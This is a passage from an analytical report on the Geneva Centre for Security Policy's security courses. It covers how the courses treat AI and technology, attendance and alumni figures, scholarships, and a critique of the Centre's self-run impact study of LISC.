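NISC is easier to enter than LISC for people outside government. It is open to mid-career professionals in ministries, international organisations, non-governmental organisations and civil society, and tuition is free for the same reason as in LISC. Candidates need the same experience of peace and security issues as for LISC, and serving officers need the same staff training. Applications for the 2027 edition close on 12 February 2027.

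### Cyber security, outer space and AI in ESC

ESC, which has run since 1997, has no technology unit. According to GCSP's *European Security Course (ESC) 2026*, its eight modules cover global security challenges, Europe's security institutions and neighbours, other regions, and the future of European security. Its entry rules are the same as NISC's, and tuition is also free.

GCSP teaches some technology through topics that cross regional boundaries. Its *European Security Course (ESC) 2024* listed cyber security alongside migration, climate change and terrorism. The Centre added outer space and the Arctic in the 2025 catalogue and kept them for 2026. According to its annual report, the 2025 edition also covered "new technologies", which the report does not specify. These may have included AI, but none of the course descriptions from 2024 to 2026 mentions it.

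AI could also come up in the lectures on the war in Ukraine and European security that staff from the Centre's International Security Dialogue Department regularly give in both ESC and LISC. The department helps run a roundtable for experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council. One of its main subjects is the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders about nuclear weapons.

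The 2026 edition included study visits to the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In GCSP's *Three Decades Advancing European Security Expertise* (2026), the two class representatives describe CERN as an example of scientists working together despite political divisions. They do not mention a visit or session on AI.

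## Who attends, and what is known of the effect

Just over half of GCSP's alumni come from Europe, and nearly two thirds work for a government. The Centre's annual report for 2025 gives no headcount for the courses on AI and other new technologies, so most of the evidence on attendance and results is about the Centre as a whole or LISC, its eight-month course.

### How many people take part

GCSP counted 1,330 course participants in 2023 and 926 in 2024, a fall of 30%. For 2025 it reports 1,960 people, but calls them "experts".

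| Year | People | Origin | Activities | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,330 course participants | 117 nationalities | 99 | 1,688 |
| 2024 | 926 course participants | 116 nationalities | 86 | 1,126 |
| 2025 | 1,960 "experts" | More than 130 countries | 85 | Not given |

The last row probably counts a broader group of people than the other two. If all 1,960 were course participants, average attendance would have risen from 11 people per activity to 23 in one year. GCSP (2025) reported 10,999 alumni for 2023. The Centre then gained 703 in 2024 and 819 in 2025, which suggests a much smaller rise in attendance. The 1,960 may include speakers, since participants and speakers together totalled 2,052 in 2024. The apparent growth from 1,330 to 1,960 is therefore poor evidence that the Centre now teaches more people.

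The reports for 2023 and 2024 also state that over 1,000 leaders from more than 174 countries attend each year. The figure of 1,000 is too high for 2024. The figure of 174 seems to cover everyone who has ever joined the network, because GCSP's *A Worldwide Network in Peace and Security* (2025) gives it as the number of nationalities in the whole alumni community.

In 2024, the crisis management team had 410 participants in its 23 courses and modules, 44% of the Centre's total for the year.

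### Region, profession and sex

According to GCSP, 53% of its alumni at the end of 2025 were from Europe, 15% from the Middle East and North Africa, 15% from sub-Saharan Africa, 9% from Asia and the Pacific, 5% from North America, 2% from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 1% from Russia and Central Asia.

Foreign governments employed 53% of participants and the Swiss government 10%. Another 29% worked for institutions outside government, 5% for companies and 2% in education. Only 0.1%, about a dozen people, worked in the media, although the Centre recommends its technology courses to journalists among others.

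These shares cover decades of graduates, so they are a poor guide to who attends now. The LISC intake has changed considerably since the first class in 1986, which consisted of six officials from the Swiss foreign and defence ministries. By 2000 the course had taught 245 people from 28 countries, and by 2020 it had taught 772 people from 92 countries, including 88 sent by Switzerland, 47 by the United States and 27 by Russia.

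The 2025 report does not break down alumni by sex, but it mentions 146 women whom the Centre supported that year through leadership courses and events. Women have become more common in LISC, and the master's degree that runs alongside it had equal numbers of women and men from 2019 until at least 2022.

### Class sizes

The long courses are small, and almost every participant comes from a different country.

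| Edition | LISC | ESC | NISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22 people, 21 countries | 21 people, 19 countries | 24 people, 24 countries |
| 2024 | 21 people, 16 countries | 21 people, 19 countries | 21 people, 21 countries |
| 2025 | 23 people, 19 countries | 23 people, 22 countries | 24 people, 23 countries |

The technology units in LISC and NISC therefore reach about 45 people a year.

The short technology courses may be similar in size to the Centre's other courses. In 2025 the course on disarmament law had 16 participants, the one on diplomacy for non-diplomats had 20 and the one on the Arms Trade Treaty had 25. Two courses on strategic foresight had 49 in total.

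A headcount is available for one course with a practical exercise close to military AI. In November 2023, GCSP taught International Disarmament Law to 13 people from governments, non-governmental organisations and universities. They did a drafting exercise on lethal autonomous weapons, which showed them how hard it is to negotiate new law on such technology. The Centre reports nothing as specific about what people learn in its technology courses.

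### Scholarships

How much the Centre's Global Scholarship Fund changes who attends depends on what it covers. For the online technology course, a fee waiver would cover almost the whole cost. The long courses are already free, so an official from a poor country would need help with travel and living costs.

The 2025 report mentions the fund once. For its 30th anniversary, the Centre published *30 Recipes for Peace*, a cookbook of dishes recommended by diplomats, officers and other leaders. The project contributes to the fund, which GCSP says supports participants from "diverse and often crisis-affected regions". The report does not give the number of scholarships or their value. In a class of 20, even two or three scholarships would noticeably change the mix of participants.

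Governments sometimes pay for individuals too. In 2023 the American mission in Geneva sponsored Laureta Lumi, of the Kosovar Centre for Security Studies, to take a leadership course for women. Sponsors can choose whom to support, so this funding probably favours people from countries that matter to the sponsor.

### The impact study of LISC

The Centre's most serious attempt to measure results is its *Impact Report* (2022), which covers LISC and the course it grew out of. Its stated aim was to find out whether participants had used what they learned, whether the contacts they made had helped them, and how their careers had developed, rather than only whether they had liked the course.

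The study relied mainly on a database and a survey. The Centre compiled the database from its own archives and from public sites such as LinkedIn. It holds 15 pieces of information per person on the 772 people who graduated between 1987 and 2020. "Over 100" graduates answered the survey in 2020 and 2021. The Centre added the views of former course directors and a selection of testimonials.

The database shows that 66 graduates became ambassadors after the course, representing 22 countries in all. The alumni also include 47 generals from 21 countries. If nobody appears in both groups, the two groups make up about one graduate in seven.

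In the survey, 78% of respondents said they had been promoted within five years of attending. Since the course, 74% had held a post in a multilateral setting, such as an international organisation or a ministry department that deals with one. Most still worked for governments or other public institutions.

The survey also asked how far:

- the respondent's institution had benefited
- the course had improved the respondent's ability to work effectively in peace and security
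- the respondent's own work was making a positive difference to peace and security

The answers to these questions are graduates' opinions of themselves and their employers. Someone who has spent eight months on a course may not want to conclude that it made no difference. A test of skills before and after the course, or a survey of respondents' managers, would have been more informative.

The study contains almost nothing about technology teaching. Its report lists technology, along with health and the environment, as a relatively new and growing part of the curriculum. None of the survey questions it describes is about technology, and none of the four graduates it profiles mentions working on AI. The survey also took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it could not have measured the effect of the Centre's later teaching on AI.

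### How much the figures prove

The report does not give how many people received the survey. If all 772 did, only about 13% replied. Graduates with successful careers and good memories of Geneva were probably more likely to answer, which would skew the results upward. The respondents were mostly European (62%) and male (83%), and 37% had graduated since 2015.

The count of ambassadors and generals does not have this problem, because the database covers every graduate, not just those who replied. But neither source has a comparison group. Ministries presumably send people they already think well of, and successful military officers and diplomats expect promotion within five years anyway. The figures would be more informative if compared with those for colleagues of the same rank who did not attend, or for applicants the Centre narrowly rejected.

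The Institute of International Education (IIE) surveyed alumni of a different programme, the International Fellowships Program, a scholarship scheme that aimed to advance social justice. It received 1,284 replies, from 33% of the alumni, and 89% of respondents attributed a promotion to the programme. This is an even higher rate than LISC alumni reported, though the two programmes had quite different purposes. The reason may be that people who win places on selective programmes tend to get promoted, which is a simpler explanation than that both programmes were excellent.

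The Centre was also evaluating its own course. Its head of learning innovation and impact led the study, and the director of ESC analysed the data. The Centre has a financial interest in the result, since it uses its graduates to attract donors. GCSP's *Alumni Community* includes an appeal for funds that says the Centre is at "a critical juncture" and needs continued support. The figures may still be accurate, but these are reasons for someone else to check them.

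### Contacts between countries

The strongest case for the long courses is that they introduce officials to people they would not otherwise meet, including people from rival states. In one example from the impact report, Mats Engman of Sweden and Urs Gerber of Switzerland were classmates in 1993 and 1994. Years later, Gerber travelled to Stockholm for a sensitive intelligence meeting and was relieved to find Engman's name on the list of participants. From 2015 to 2017 the two men, by then major generals, led their countries' delegations to the commission that helps supervise the Korean armistice. Engman said that having a colleague one has known for years "should not be underestimated".

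Sweden and Switzerland are hardly rivals, so the example shows that contacts can last but not that they can survive a conflict. Gerber's other memory is more relevant. He believed his class was the first to include people from the former Soviet Union, and he recalled three of them explaining their countries' disputes over minority rights and the Russian language. He said this taught the Western participants a great deal too.

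Engman also remembered a professor who explained one week why it made perfect sense for Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait, and the next week why it made no sense. Engman concluded that he should be cautious whenever someone expresses a strong opinion about international affairs. That lesson would be useful to an official listening to confident predictions about AI, and it goes out of date more slowly than facts about the technology.

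The short technology courses are unlikely to bring the same benefits. Engman and Gerber spent nine months together and went skiing, while participants in the 2025 course on transformative technologies had 7.5 hours of live online sessions. They may have learned something useful about AI, but they had little time to form friendships that would help in a crisis.

Former participants can meet again through the alumni network. In 2024 GCSP brought alumni together in Paris to discuss AI ethics and the military use of AI, with speakers including Jean-Marc Rickli and Max Kendrick of UNESCO. The network held nine events on particular themes in 2025, but none had AI in its title.

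### Course surveys, testimonials and the ISO certificate

The Centre also surveys participants during some courses. In 2024, 88% of those on its courses for defence attachés (officers posted to embassies) confirmed benefits such as greater trust and better communication with other countries, and 98% believed that the courses would have a strong positive effect on peace, security and stability. They answered before returning to work, so the second figure measures their expectations.

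GCSP also claimed that these courses had "a strong continental impact", as measured by the Global Peace Index, which rates how peaceful countries are. Its evidence is a table that lists the number of participants from each continent next to that continent's average score. The table doesn't show whether the courses made any country more peaceful.

A self-paced course on the Arms Trade Treaty, which ran on an AI-powered platform, received a satisfaction score of 4.9 out of 5 in 2024, with over 100 active participants. The score suggests that participants enjoyed the course, but it doesn't measure how much they learned.

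The Centre published two anonymous testimonials for the 2025 technology course. One praises its "academic depth, excellent organization, and genuine human interaction". The other, which is more informative, describes the course as a guide for policymakers to the issues they should consider when they design policies or form a national position on new technologies. That is a plausible benefit of a short course, though the participant does not mention a policy that changed because of it. The Centre chose which comments to print, so they don't show what the typical participant thought.

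GCSP also holds a certificate for ISO 9001:2015, an international standard for quality management. To obtain it, an organisation must pass audits that cover areas such as its attention to customers, its managers' commitment and its efforts to improve. The certificate is useful evidence that the Centre is well organised, but it does not measure what participants learn, and a well-run course could still teach out-of-date material about AI.

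### What clients' decisions suggest

A review by the Swiss government or another outside body would be stronger evidence than the Centre's own studies. Clients' decisions to hire the Centre are weaker outside evidence, though the clients do pay for its work. The European Commission gave the Centre a long-term contract to train its officials in crisis management. The Centre also won what it calls a highly competitive United Nations tender to design a leadership programme for women in humanitarian work.

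The clearest practical result is in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where a local training centre took over GCSP's military diplomacy course in 2024, after GCSP had taught it in Sarajevo for more than ten years. The local centre runs the course mainly for other Balkan countries. This shows that GCSP can help another institution build teaching that continues without it. All three examples concern subjects other than AI, so they are evidence of GCSP's general teaching ability but not of the quality of its technology courses.
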